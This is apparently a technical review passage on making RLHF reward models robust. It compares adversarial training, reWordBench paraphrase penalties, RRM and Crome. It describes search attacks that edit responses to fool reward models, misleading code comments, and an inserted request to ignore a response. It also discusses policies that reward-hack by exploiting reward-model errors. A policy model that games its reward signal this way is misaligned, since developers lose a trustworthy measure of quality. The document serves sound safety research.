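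How much this matters for RLHF depends on how hard a policy searches. The large budget allows an attack to try about 131,000 versions of a single response. During the study's training, the policy wrote only four responses to each prompt, or roughly 330,000 in the whole run, so the attacks search far more intensively per prompt. However, a policy can learn a trick on one prompt and use it on thousands of others, while each attack starts from scratch. The number of steps an attack needs is therefore useful for comparing reward models, but it doesn't predict when a policy will start to exploit one.

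### Larger and more accurate reward models

To test whether more accurate reward models are harder to fool, Tamber and colleagues attacked three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which as far as they know had no adversarial training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that these models learned from 26 million preference pairs, and gives their accuracy.

| Parameters | RewardBench 2 | PPE votes | Simple edits succeed | Token swaps succeed | Plausible word swaps succeed | Inserted sentences succeed |
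|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 64.3 | 66.6% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 74.7 | 69.1% | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.1 | 77.3% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The largest model is almost 20 points more accurate than the smallest on RewardBench 2 and 11 points more accurate on the votes, but it is about as easy to attack. The middle model, with 3 billion parameters, is the hardest to attack. With only one model of each size, this could be an accident of particular training runs, so it doesn't show that 3 billion parameters is the best size. The results do show that a developer can't infer robustness from accuracy. The largest model also gave two versions of the gibberish attack by Zhang and colleagues average scores of 33.6 and 43.8, compared with 17.5 for reference answers written by GPT-5.

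Accuracy is a poor guide to robustness because the test pairs contain ordinary responses, while the attacks produce text unlike them. Additional ordinary training data may still improve robustness. Skywork's 3-billion-parameter model started from the same Llama model as Tamber and colleagues' smaller reward model. Without adversarial training, it resisted attacks about as well as their combined model and agreed with voters 8 points more often. The comparison is rough, since the two experiments may have used different prompts, but it suggests that a developer with millions of good preference pairs might gain more from them than from adversarial training. Few developers have that much data, and Skywork did not release its pairs.

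### Agreement with human votes

Tamber and colleagues tested their own reward models on the PPE votes and on RewardBench 2.

| Parameters | Training | PPE votes | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 61.3% | 65.3 |
| 3 billion | Combined, medium | 60.7% | 65.1 |
| 3 billion | Combined, high | 61.4% | 64.4 |
| 8 billion | Ordinary | 63.4% | 70.3 |
| 8 billion | Combined, medium | 64.2% | 71.4 |
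| 8 billion | Combined, high | 63.9% | 70.3 |

Frick and colleagues don't give the number of tied votes, so only a lower limit on the sampling error can be calculated. If two models had been scored on separate tests, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of at least 0.5 points. None of the four changes is more than twice that.

Since the models were scored on the same pairs, the true error could be smaller. The largest change is the 0.8-point gain for the 8-billion-parameter model at medium strength. With no ties, that would be a net gain of about 128 pairs. This exceeds two standard errors if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 4,100 pairs, a quarter of the total. If a third of the votes were ties, the limit would be about 1,800 pairs, or 17% of the remainder. Two models trained on the same data could disagree more or less often than that, so the gain may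 be real, but the evidence is borderline. The 0.6-point drop for the smaller model would be significant only if the models disagreed even less often.

The study's other reward models give a better idea of the noise. Tamber and colleagues trained 12 further versions of the 3-billion-parameter model, using each of the four methods alone at three strengths. Together with the two combined models, that makes 14 adversarially trained versions. Their accuracy on the votes ranged from 60.6% to 61.6%, with an average of 61.1%. Ordinary training gave 61.3%. Four versions did better than that, nine did worse and one was equal. There is no sign of a gain at this size, and any average loss is probably a few tenths of a point. (All of these models are only slightly better than the rule that always picks the longer response, which scores 59.8%.)

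The RewardBench 2 scores lead to the same conclusion. Malik and colleagues weight all six domains equally in the total, including the two small ones, which raises the standard error to about 1.3 points. The larger model's gain of 1.1 points at medium strength and the smaller model's loss of 0.9 at high strength are both within that error. The 14 adversarially trained versions of the smaller model averaged 65.2, almost exactly the same as the version with ordinary training. The best of them, trained strongly on inserted sentences, reached 67.3, but the highest of 14 noisy scores is probably partly luck.

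We would expect these results if adversarial training corrects errors that rarely occur in the test. The chat models that wrote the PPE responses seldom scramble words or insert unrelated sentences. On wrong responses altered by simple edits, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 6.7% to 37.3%. Even if its 0.6-point loss on the votes is real, its overall agreement would rise on any test where more than 2% of the pairs included such responses.

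### Policies trained with the reward models

The researchers then trained policies against the reward models using a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to PPO, with the drift penalty $\beta$ set to 0.01 or 0.02. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, compared the 8-billion-parameter policies on 1,774 prompts. It received each pair of responses in both orders and gave a score from −2 to 2.

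At the lower penalty, policies trained with the medium-strength combined reward model won 46.3% of comparisons against policies trained with the ordinary one and lost 42.6%. At the higher penalty, they won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. The high-strength reward model gave similar results, and the judge had no significant preference between policies trained at medium and high strength.

The gap between wins and losses has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the lead of 3.7 points at the lower penalty is less than two standard errors, while the lead of 6.2 at the higher penalty is nearly three. Tamber and colleagues report that all four advantages over the ordinary reward model are statistically significant. Their one-sided test uses the judge's scores, which also reflect how much better a response is. The test accounts for variation between prompts but not between training runs, and the paper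 reports no repeated runs. The judge's instructions also list style and structure among the criteria, so some of the advantage could come from presentation.

A small improvement is plausible even though the reward models were no more accurate on ordinary pairs. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker prompt categories predicted how popular the policies trained with it were better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any area. They studied nine reward models, and the weaknesses were in ordinary subjects such as mathematics and coding rather than in unusual text.

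### What the smaller drift means

Policies trained with the combined reward models also stayed closer to their starting point. The KL divergence per token tended to be highest with the ordinary reward model, lower with medium adversarial training and lowest with high. Tamber and colleagues interpret the smaller drift and the judge's preferences as signs of less reward hacking.

Another possible explanation is that the new reward models change the policy more slowly because they give its likely responses nearly equal scores, which Razin and colleagues linked to slow training. Adversarial training could have this effect because it teaches the reward model to react less to changes in the text.

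The way the researchers processed the rewards makes this less likely. Besides rescaling each reward model's scores before training, they subtracted the average reward for each prompt's four responses, then divided the results by their spread across the whole batch. If one reward model scores two responses 1 and −1, another scores them 0.1 and −0.1, and the same ratio holds for every prompt, the policy receives the same signal from both. The signals could still differ in consistency. A reward model that favors long answers on every prompt pushes the policy steadily in one direction, while the pushes from one that scores each response on its content partly cancel out. Less drift of that sort would be a benefit, but random errors in the scores would also cancel out and reduce drift.

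The table shows the judge's average score for each trained policy against the starting model. A positive score means the judge preferred the trained policy.

| Reward model | Penalty of 0.01 | Penalty of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.29 | +0.21 |
| Combined, medium | +0.34 | +0.32 |
| Combined, high | +0.34 | +0.32 |

Weaker optimization doesn't fully explain the benefit, because raising the penalty on the ordinary reward model, which also weakens optimization, made its policy worse. At the same penalty, the combined reward models produced better policies than the ordinary one, with less drift, so these policies seem to have gained more quality for each unit of drift.

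But the table also gives little sign of reward hacking in the strict sense, where the score rises while true quality falls. Lowering the penalty improved the ordinary reward model's policy, but should have made it worse if quality had already begun to fall. The advantage of adversarial training was also smaller at the lower penalty, although it should have been largest there because the policy has more freedom to exploit errors. Gao and colleagues observed the fall in quality by optimizing policies much further than was useful, and Aouad and colleagues point out that the point where it begins must depend on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. Here the reward models learned from more than 70,000 pairs and the policies made only one pass through the prompts, so the policies may never have reached that point.

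The adversarially trained reward models probably guided the policies slightly better, but there is no evidence yet that they prevent a collapse in quality. To test whether they do, the researchers would have to train the policies longer, until those using the ordinary reward model got worse, and then compare the quality of all the policies at equal drift.

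## Training reward models to score paraphrases alike

A paraphrase, unlike a typo or an unrelated sentence, leaves a response as good as it was, so it should get the same score as the original. In March 2025, Wu and colleagues, at Meta and MIT, trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike. The model was more robust to many kinds of altered text, including kinds it had not seen in training, but its accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs fell by about 3 points. A year later, Tamber and colleagues found that paraphrase training gave almost no protection against their attacks.

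### 28 changes that should not alter the order

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by taking response pairs from RewardBench and changing them in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. Nine changes use fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the responses. Ten imitate everyday noise, including typos, machine paraphrases and Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety prompts. One of these adds the comment "# bad" after each line of a correct Python program and "# good" after each line of an incorrect one, without changing what the programs do.

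Most of the changes affect both responses equally. Quotation marks arguably make a response look worse, so a lower score could be fair, but they shouldn't change which response scores higher. The researchers therefore counted how often each reward model still preferred the right response. The table gives results for four of the seven scoring models they took from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024.

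| Change | Skywork, 8 billion | URM, 8 billion | InternLM2, 20 billion | Skywork, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 85% → 73% | 88% → 80% | 83% → 68% |
| Typos from neighboring keys | 91% → 87% | 85% → 84% | 88% → 82% | 83% → 66% |
| Right response quoted before the prompt, with a request to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 87% → 44% | 92% → 83% | 79% → 64% |
| Misleading code comments | 93% → 22% | 86% → 15% | 96% → 56% | 80% → 39% |
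| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 98% → 91% | 94% → 95% | 91% → 71% |

Three of the four reward models did much worse than guessing when the code comments were misleading. Swapping the answer formats lowered the smaller Skywork model's accuracy by 22 points but did not lower InternLM2's, so a reward model can score well on the mathematics pairs without relying on the format. The reward model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs no longer ranked first after 18 of the 28 changes.

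Some of these drops may not reflect a flaw in the reward model. One change encodes the prompt by shifting each letter two places along the alphabet, but the accompanying explanation describes a shift of 13. If a reward model can't decode the prompt, it can only guess which response is better. The researchers checked examples by hand but did not ask people to compare the altered responses, so reWordBench measures whether a model still matches RewardBench's answers, not whether it agrees with people.

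### The penalty for unequal scores

Wu and colleagues trained their own reward models on HelpSteer2, which contains ratings of individual responses. Llama 3 70B paraphrased each response, and the reward model learned to minimize

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the rating, $\tilde y$ is the paraphrase of response $y$, and $\alpha$ is usually 10. For comparison, they trained another model that treats the paraphrase as an ordinary example with the same rating:

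$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\big(r(x,\tilde y)-s\big)^2.$$

Suppose the rating is 3. One model scores the response 3.5 and its paraphrase 2.5, while another scores both 2.5. Under the second formula, both models have a loss of 0.5. Under the first, their losses are 10.25 and 0.25, respectively.

The two formulas differ mainly in how heavily they penalize unequal scores. Half of the second formula equals the squared error of the average of the two scores, plus a quarter of the squared gap between them. Adding paraphrases as ordinary data therefore also penalizes the gap, but with a weight of 1/4, compared with 10 for the explicit penalty.

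The penalty can't work alone, because a model that gives every response the same score would satisfy it perfectly. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of failure in a model that answers questions about medical images. When trained only to be consistent across paraphrases, the model learned to give the same answer, such as "Yes", to every question.

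Even with the rating term, the penalty can remove useful information. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of uncorrelated features, each with a variance of 1. If a feature has covariance $c$ with the rating and its mean squared change under paraphrasing is $D$, its best weight is $c/(1+\alpha D)$. With $\alpha=10$, a feature that paraphrasing never changes keeps its full weight, one with $D=0.1$ loses half, and one with $D=1$ loses 91%. Features of the wording lose weight whether or not people care about them. Length may lose little, since a paraphrase is often about as long as the original.

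### What the penalty cost on the original pairs

The table compares standard training, training with paraphrases as ordinary data, and training with the penalty. The accuracies on altered pairs are averages over all the changes that apply to each category.

| Category | Original: standard | Original: added data | Original: penalty | Altered: standard | Altered: added data | Altered: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
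| Chat | 93.6% | 93.0% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 80.8% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 67.5% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 79.8% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 85.2% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 67.0% | 69.1% |

With the penalty, accuracy on the original pairs fell in every category, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Weighting all 2,985 pairs equally gives an overall loss of about 3.2 points, or 97 pairs. That is more than three standard errors, even by the crude formula that treats the two accuracies as coming from separate tests. Adv-RM, REFORM and the four methods that Tamber and colleagues combined all had smaller effects on ordinary pairs, though they were measured on different tests.

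On altered pairs, accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points in three categories and fell by 2.2 points in Safety. Wu and colleagues emphasize the accuracy gap between original and altered pairs, which shrank by roughly half in Chat Hard. But the gap also shrinks when a model gets worse on the original pairs, and that decline accounts for 4.2 of the 7.8 points by which the gap shrank in Chat Hard and for all of the shrinkage in Safety.

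Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common altered text is. In Chat, the penalty raises overall accuracy only if more than 42% of the pairs are altered. The threshold is 54% in Chat Hard and 35% in Reasoning. In Safety, the penalty doesn't raise overall accuracy at any proportion of altered pairs.

The trade-off is much better for some individual changes. For example, when the right response appeared before the prompt with a request to ignore that response, accuracy depended on the strength of the penalty.

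| Penalty weight $\alpha$ | Original pairs | Altered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.5% | 28.2% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 80.8% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 57.1% |
| 10 | 82.6% | 65.8% |
| 20 | 80.2% | 72.0% |

At a penalty weight of 10, the model gained almost 38 points on the altered pairs and lost 3 on the originals. The training paraphrases contained no such instructions, so the gain on the altered pairs is transfer. One possible explanation is that the standard model marks down any response that repeats text it was told to ignore. Paraphrasing removes exact repetition, so the penalty would make the model rely on it less. Accuracy on the original pairs also rises and falls by 2 or 3 points between neighboring penalty weights, which suggests that separate training runs vary by about that much.

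Training on paraphrases sometimes improved accuracy more under other changes than under paraphrasing. In Chat Hard, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 6.6 points before the training and 6.4 after, while the average fall under the other changes shrank from 17.1 points to 8.9. The test paraphrases reword both the prompt and the responses, but the training paraphrases reworded only the responses.

### Whether the original pairs reward overfitting

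Wu and colleagues argue that the losses in accuracy on the original pairs matter less than they seem to. A model that had memorized RewardBench could score 100% on the original pairs and 0% on the altered ones, so they think accuracy on the altered pairs better indicates a model's quality in real use.

This argument is reasonable for the leading models, whose developers could see their RewardBench scores. The answer formats in the mathematics pairs are a clear example of a shortcut. The argument is weaker for the models in the table above, because the researchers trained them on HelpSteer2 with mostly default settings, which gave them little opportunity to memorize RewardBench. They could have learned habits from HelpSteer2 that also happen to work on RewardBench, but a habit that works on two separately built datasets may reflect something people actually prefer.

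Overfitting also can't explain the Safety results, where accuracy fell on both original and altered pairs. The researchers suggest that accuracy fell because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples. But they also point out that it has no explicit code or arithmetic, and accuracy on the altered Reasoning pairs still rose. Adding paraphrases as ordinary data lowered accuracy on the original Safety pairs by 4.8 points, so most of the 5.7-point loss may come from the paraphrases rather than the penalty.

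The altered pairs also aren't typical of what people read, since few users write their prompts in cipher or label working code as bad. Human choices between ordinary responses would have been a better test, because they could show whether a model had stopped relying on a shortcut or stopped recognizing something people actually prefer.

### Paraphrases that change the meaning

The penalty assumes that a paraphrase deserves the same score as the original. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, checked this for reward models that rate a robot's progress on a written instruction from 1 to 5. At least one of two annotators thought the meaning had changed in 25 of 210 machine-made rewrites of such instructions (12%). Three language models working together caught 24 of the 25, so the team used them as a filter.

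Wu and colleagues describe no such filter for their training paraphrases. If even a few percent of these lost a fact or softened a refusal, the penalty trained the reward model to give similar scores to responses that differ in ways people care about. The true share could be well below 12%, since some of the robot instructions were rewritten radically, from an action to perform into a goal to reach.

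Jeung and colleagues also trained a robot reward model with a similar penalty on filtered paraphrases, and both consistency and accuracy improved. For the most radical rewrites, the share of recordings that received both a failing and a passing score fell from 20.0% to 5.7%. The average error against human-checked ratings fell from 1.02 points to 0.37. However, they appear to have started from a general-purpose model with no training on robot ratings. An existing reward model of the same size, trained by other researchers on robot recordings, reached 8.6% and 0.46 points. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the ratings rather than the penalty. Progress on a task is also more clear-cut than preference between two responses, so a consistent score is less likely to hide a real difference in quality.

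### Policies improved with the new reward model

Wu and colleagues used their reward models to choose the best of 64 policy responses to each RewardBench prompt and to each of 3,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They also fine-tuned the policy on responses chosen this way. Two LLM judges, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, compared the results.

Both judges preferred the responses chosen with the penalized reward model in every setting, by at most 59% to 41%. The improved policies won 60% to 80% of comparisons with the starting policy. In the best-of-64 tests, the penalized model must therefore have ranked the policy's own responses better by the judges' standards, even though it was less accurate on the original RewardBench pairs.

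LLM judges tend to favor long responses, so the researchers repeated the comparison with Llama on pairs that differed in length by at most three tokens. The penalized model won 58% of the time on RewardBench prompts, 57% on UltraFeedback prompts and 52% after fine-tuning. Each figure comes from 100 to 250 pairs and has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so the advantage after fine-tuning could easily be chance.

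Llama 3 70B had also written the training paraphrases, so it might favor a reward model trained on its own wording. The Qwen judge agreed with it, which makes this less of a concern, but no people rated the responses. Choosing among 64 responses is fairly mild optimization, with a KL divergence of about 3.2, so the experiment doesn't test whether the penalty prevents reward hacking in long training.

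### Paraphrase training against searched attacks

Tamber and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter reward model with a similar penalty. Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model, paraphrased both responses in each training pair, and the penalty was the squared difference between the scores of each response and its paraphrase. The table gives the attack success rates and the accuracy at three penalty strengths.

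| Penalty weight | Simple edits | Token swaps | Plausible word swaps | PPE votes | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 61.3% | 65.3 |
| 1/2048 | 86.3% | 93.0% | 97.7% | 61.0% | 64.5 |
| 1/1024 | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 60.7% | 64.6 |
| 1/512 | 92.3% | 96.0% | 98.7% | 61.2% | 64.3 |

The weakest penalty gave the most protection, and the strongest gave almost none. Across penalty strengths, the rank correlation between the penalty and the number of steps an attack needed was 0.14 for simple edits, 0.01 for token swaps and 0.09 for plausible word swaps. For training directly on simple edits, the correlation with resistance to them was 0.92. Inserted sentences raised the score about as often as before, and rerankers became slightly easier to attack with simple edits and token swaps. Tamber and colleagues therefore left paraphrases out of their combined training.

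The PPE column is the best evidence on whether paraphrase training changes agreement with people. All three versions agreed with voters slightly less often than the standard model, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, which is about what sampling error alone would produce. On RewardBench 2 they scored 0.7 to 1.0 points lower, also within the error. A penalty this weak seems to do little harm, but the result doesn't show whether the same is true of a penalty as strong as the one Wu and colleagues used.

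### How far the two results conflict

Wu and colleagues made fixed changes, usually to both responses, without looking at the reward model's scores. Tamber and colleagues edited only the rejected response and kept the edits that raised its score. Even if a reward model's scores become much more stable under fixed changes, a search like this can still find edits that make it score the rejected response above the preferred one.

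Training that halves the effect of edits on a reward model's scores can nearly eliminate errors under fixed changes while leaving an attacker's success rate at 100%. Suppose the right response scores 2 points above the wrong one, and a fixed change shifts each score independently by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The order reverses about 8% of the time, or 0.2% if training halves the shifts. Now suppose an attacker tries 256 small edits at each step, whose effects have a standard deviation of 0.02, and keeps the best one. Each step gains about 0.056 points, so the attack succeeds after 36 steps. Halving the effects raises this to 71 steps, still far below the limit of 512. Wu and colleagues expected attacks aimed at a particular model to do more damage than their fixed changes.

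This can't be the whole explanation, because paraphrase training did not delay the attacks consistently either. Simple edits took an average of 98 steps before training and between 121 and 158 after it, but token swaps took 94 before training and 91 with the strongest penalty.

The strength of the penalty probably matters more. The first study penalizes a 1-point gap between the scores of a response and its paraphrase ten times as heavily as a 1-point error in the predicted rating. In the second, at the middle strength, the same gap adds only about 0.001 to the loss, while the ordinary loss averages 0.17. The gap would have to reach 13 points for the penalty to equal the ordinary loss. Scores trained on preference pairs can spread more widely than ratings, so comparing the raw weights exaggerates the difference, but the second penalty still looks much weaker.

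Tamber and colleagues used such small weights because they kept only those that lowered the loss on ordinary held-out pairs. The best weight was 1/1024 for paraphrases and 1/2 for simple edits. Part of this difference arises because a paraphrase changes far more of the text than a single edit does. It may also mean that scoring paraphrases equally starts to conflict with ordinary preferences at quite small weights, which would fit the losses that Wu and colleagues found on the original pairs. If so, their selection rule would have excluded the weights at which paraphrase training offers real protection.

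The studies conflict over how widely paraphrase training protects a reward model, but neither result refutes the other. Running the search attacks on a model trained with a strong penalty would show whether the penalty's strength explains the conflict. Running reWordBench on the models of Tamber and colleagues would be easier because those models have been released. Another team has already applied reWordBench's 28 changes to other reward models in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025).

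## RRM and Crome: training pairs that separate content from length and format

Researchers can also build extra training pairs without searching for responses that fool a particular reward model. RRM makes them from responses already in the training data, and Crome has a language model edit those responses. Comparing these methods with Adv-RM and REFORM helps show what a search adds. RRM and Crome raised RewardBench accuracy by several points, compared with 0.7 points for Adv-RM. But neither team tested its reward models against human choices, and Crome's accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs fell by about half a point.

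### Features a response would have under any prompt

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) assume that a preference can depend both on how well a response answers its prompt and on features of the response that would be the same for any prompt, such as its length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. They want the reward model to respond only to how well the response answers the prompt.

Ordinary preference data can't reliably teach a reward model to separate content from length and format, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. If 80% of the preferred responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by always choosing the longer response, without using the prompt. If the better response were always longer too, no amount of such data could distinguish a preference for quality from a preference for length.

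### Mixing in responses to other prompts

For each training prompt, Liu and colleagues pick two other examples at random and borrow their preferred and rejected responses. Together with the prompt's own two responses, this makes six responses and 15 possible pairs:

- The original pair keeps its label.
- Eight pairs set one of the prompt's own responses against a borrowed one. The prompt's own response wins, even if it is the one people rejected.
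- Six pairs contain two borrowed responses, and the label is a tie.

If the prompt asks for the capital of Peru, the rejected answer "Lima, I think" beats a well-written recipe for boiled eggs, and the recipe ties with a poem about autumn.

In one of the study's tests, the researchers added a surface feature, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", to 10% of the preferred responses and none of the rejected ones. The table shows the effect of the mixed pairs on this feature, with expected counts for 1,000 prompts if all of those pairs go into training.

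| Kind of pair | Pairs | Phrase only in the winner | Phrase only in the loser | Phrase in one of two tied responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | none |
| Own response against a borrowed one | 8,000 | 380 | 380 | none |
| Two borrowed responses | 6,000 | none | none | 580 |

In the original pairs, a response with the phrase always beats one without it. In the full set, such a response wins 480 times, loses 380 and ties 580. Counting a tie as half a win, the phrase predicts the winner only 53% of the time.

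The researchers then added the phrase at random to new responses and had each reward model choose the best of 8 or 64. RRM chose responses with the phrase less often than an ordinary reward model trained on the same altered data. A similar test with an emoji gave the same result. These are RRM's best-controlled experiments, because the researchers knew that the phrase and the emoji had nothing to do with quality.

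For RRM, Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of the mixed pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the label. A tie counts as 0.5, so they kept a tied pair if the model favored one response with a probability of 0.7 or more. About a third of the checked pairs met this threshold, and the training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. Because this filter selects for the reward model's mistakes, RRM is a less clean test of what a search adds, even though it doesn't search for new text that causes mistakes.

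The selection also affected length. The preferred response was longer in about 60% of the original pairs, but preferred responses in RRM's training set were shorter on average than rejected ones. An ordinary reward model that favors longer responses will mostly misjudge mixed pairs in which the correct response is short, so those pairs pass the filter.

Training on the mixed pairs does not guarantee that surface features stop influencing a reward model, although Liu and colleagues claim to prove that it does. A reward model could prefer relevant responses to irrelevant ones and use length only to choose between two relevant responses. It would get every mixed pair right, because a relevant response beats an irrelevant one and two irrelevant responses tie. On the original pairs, it could still rely on length as much as before. The mixed pairs may make this behavior harder to learn, but only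 experiments can show whether they remove it.

### RRM on RewardBench

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google chat model with 9 billion parameters. The reward model reads both responses together and predicts which is better, instead of scoring each one separately. The last column shows the estimated change in the number of correct answers, calculated from the size of each section.

| Section | Ordinary training | RRM | Change in points | Change in pairs |
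|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77 | 96.51 | −1.26 | −5 |
| Chat-Hard | 51.54 | 65.57 | +14.03 | +64 |
| Safety | 78.54 | 83.90 | +5.36 | +40 |
| Reasoning | 94.58 | 90.62 | −3.96 | −57 |
| Average of sections | 80.61 | 84.15 | +3.54 | +42 |

The score rises from 80.61% to 84.15% when each section has equal weight, but by only about 1.4 points when each pair does. The gain in Chat-Hard and the loss in Reasoning are both about four standard errors, so sampling error explains neither.

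The Chat-Hard gain has replicated. When the Crome team trained RRM on other data, with three base models and two kinds of reward model, Chat-Hard accuracy rose by 7 to 13 points in all six comparisons. But many of the wrong answers in Chat-Hard are good responses to a slightly different prompt, and RRM trains the reward model to reject responses to other prompts. The gain comes from this training transferring to harder cases of the same failure, so it doesn't show that the reward model relies less on length or format.

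Liu and colleagues suggest that Reasoning didn't benefit because surface features matter less in mathematics and code, which might explain the lack of a gain but not a loss of 4 points. The reward model may have scored lower because it relied less on format, which differs between correct and incorrect answers in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. In the Crome team's comparisons, however, RRM raised Reasoning accuracy in five of six cases, so the loss may depend on the training data.

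### Policies trained with RRM

AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge to compare a policy's responses with GPT-4's. The benchmark reports win rates with and without a statistical correction for length. Liu and colleagues tested best-of-64 selection and policies trained with DPO. They also included ODIN, an earlier method that targets only length.

| Reward model | Use | Corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
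|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best of 64 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

For DPO, the length-corrected win rate rose by 19 points but the raw one by only 2, so most of the corrected gain comes from shorter responses that win about as often. The best-of-64 result is more impressive because the responses RRM selected were 41% shorter yet had a raw win rate 5 points higher, even though the judge tends to favor longer responses. The shorter responses also suggest that the reward model relies less on length in practice, despite the loophole in the argument.

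On MT-Bench, where an LLM judge grades two-turn conversations out of 10, the DPO policy's score rose from 7.27 to 8.31. Without the tied pairs, the score was 8.44, and the corrected AlpacaEval win rate fell by less than a point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the pairs that match a relevant response with an irrelevant one.

None of these experiments trained a policy long enough to look for a collapse in quality. Bukharin and colleagues did, and found that training was more stable with Adv-RM than with RRM. An adversarial search may therefore add little on curated test pairs but more under heavy optimization, where the policy produces text unlike any borrowed response.

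### Crome's edited responses

RRM's mixed pairs teach a reward model that relevance matters, but not that accuracy does, since a wrong answer to the right question is still preferred to an off-topic one. In June 2025, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to fill this gap with Crome, presented in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Their causal model separates qualities that determine how good an answer is, such as accuracy, from features that merely accompany good answers in the training data.

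To build the pairs, Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a question and its two answers and lists five qualities that matter for that question. It then rewrites the preferred answer to be worse in one quality, or the rejected answer to be better in one, while trying to leave everything else unchanged. The better of the original and the rewrite becomes the preferred answer in a new pair.

In the paper's example, the user wants a table of two causes of global warming. The preferred answer explains that greenhouse gases trap heat. In the less accurate version, the gases "make the sky brighter" instead, and the reward model learns to prefer the original answer.

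An edit meant to change one quality of an answer often changes others. To make the same answer less clear, Gemini deleted the explanation of how the gases warm the planet, which also made the answer shorter and less complete. A language model checked whether only clarity had changed and approved the edit. A reward model could learn from this pair that longer answers are better.

Crome's other kind of pair is meant to prevent this. One might expect it to contain edits of irrelevant features, but the main version of Crome edits nothing here. It attaches two existing answers, including edited ones, to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. The loss for a tie is

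$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 for a gap of 2 points. (The paper's formula for the total loss has the wrong sign in front of this term, which would reward large gaps.)

These ties leave the same loophole as RRM's. Srivastava and colleagues write that the model learns to reward bullet points "only if the content of the answer is relevant to the query". A model that follows this rule still rewards bullet points in every relevant answer.

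Crome uses the same 0.2 filter as RRM, and its final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original one.

### Crome's accuracy by category

The researchers trained on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 pairs, and compared Crome with ordinary training and RRM. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9b-it, averaged over three training runs. It covers Bradley-Terry models and pairwise models, the kind used in RRM's main experiment.

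| Test | Pairwise: ordinary | Pairwise: RRM | Pairwise: Crome | Bradley-Terry: ordinary | Bradley-Terry: RRM | Bradley-Terry: Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| Chat-Hard | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
| RewardBench average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
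| reWordBench average | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 | 61.5 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| Held-out UltraFeedback | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.0 |

Crome outperforms RRM mainly on Safety and Reasoning, where the qualities it edits matter most. On Chat-Hard, RRM did better in three of the six comparisons across base models.

reWordBench was not public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. The pairwise version of Crome beat the other models on 21 of 23 kinds of change, and the gap between its accuracy on original and altered pairs was 15 points, compared with 21 for ordinary training. None of these changes appeared in its training data, which makes this fairly good evidence of transfer.

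The last row of the table is the closest test of agreement on ordinary pairs, and Crome lost about half a point there with both kinds of reward model. The paper calls UltraFeedback human preference data, but its ratings come from GPT-4. The labels for the other results come from the way researchers built the pairs, so none of the table's results is based on human choices.

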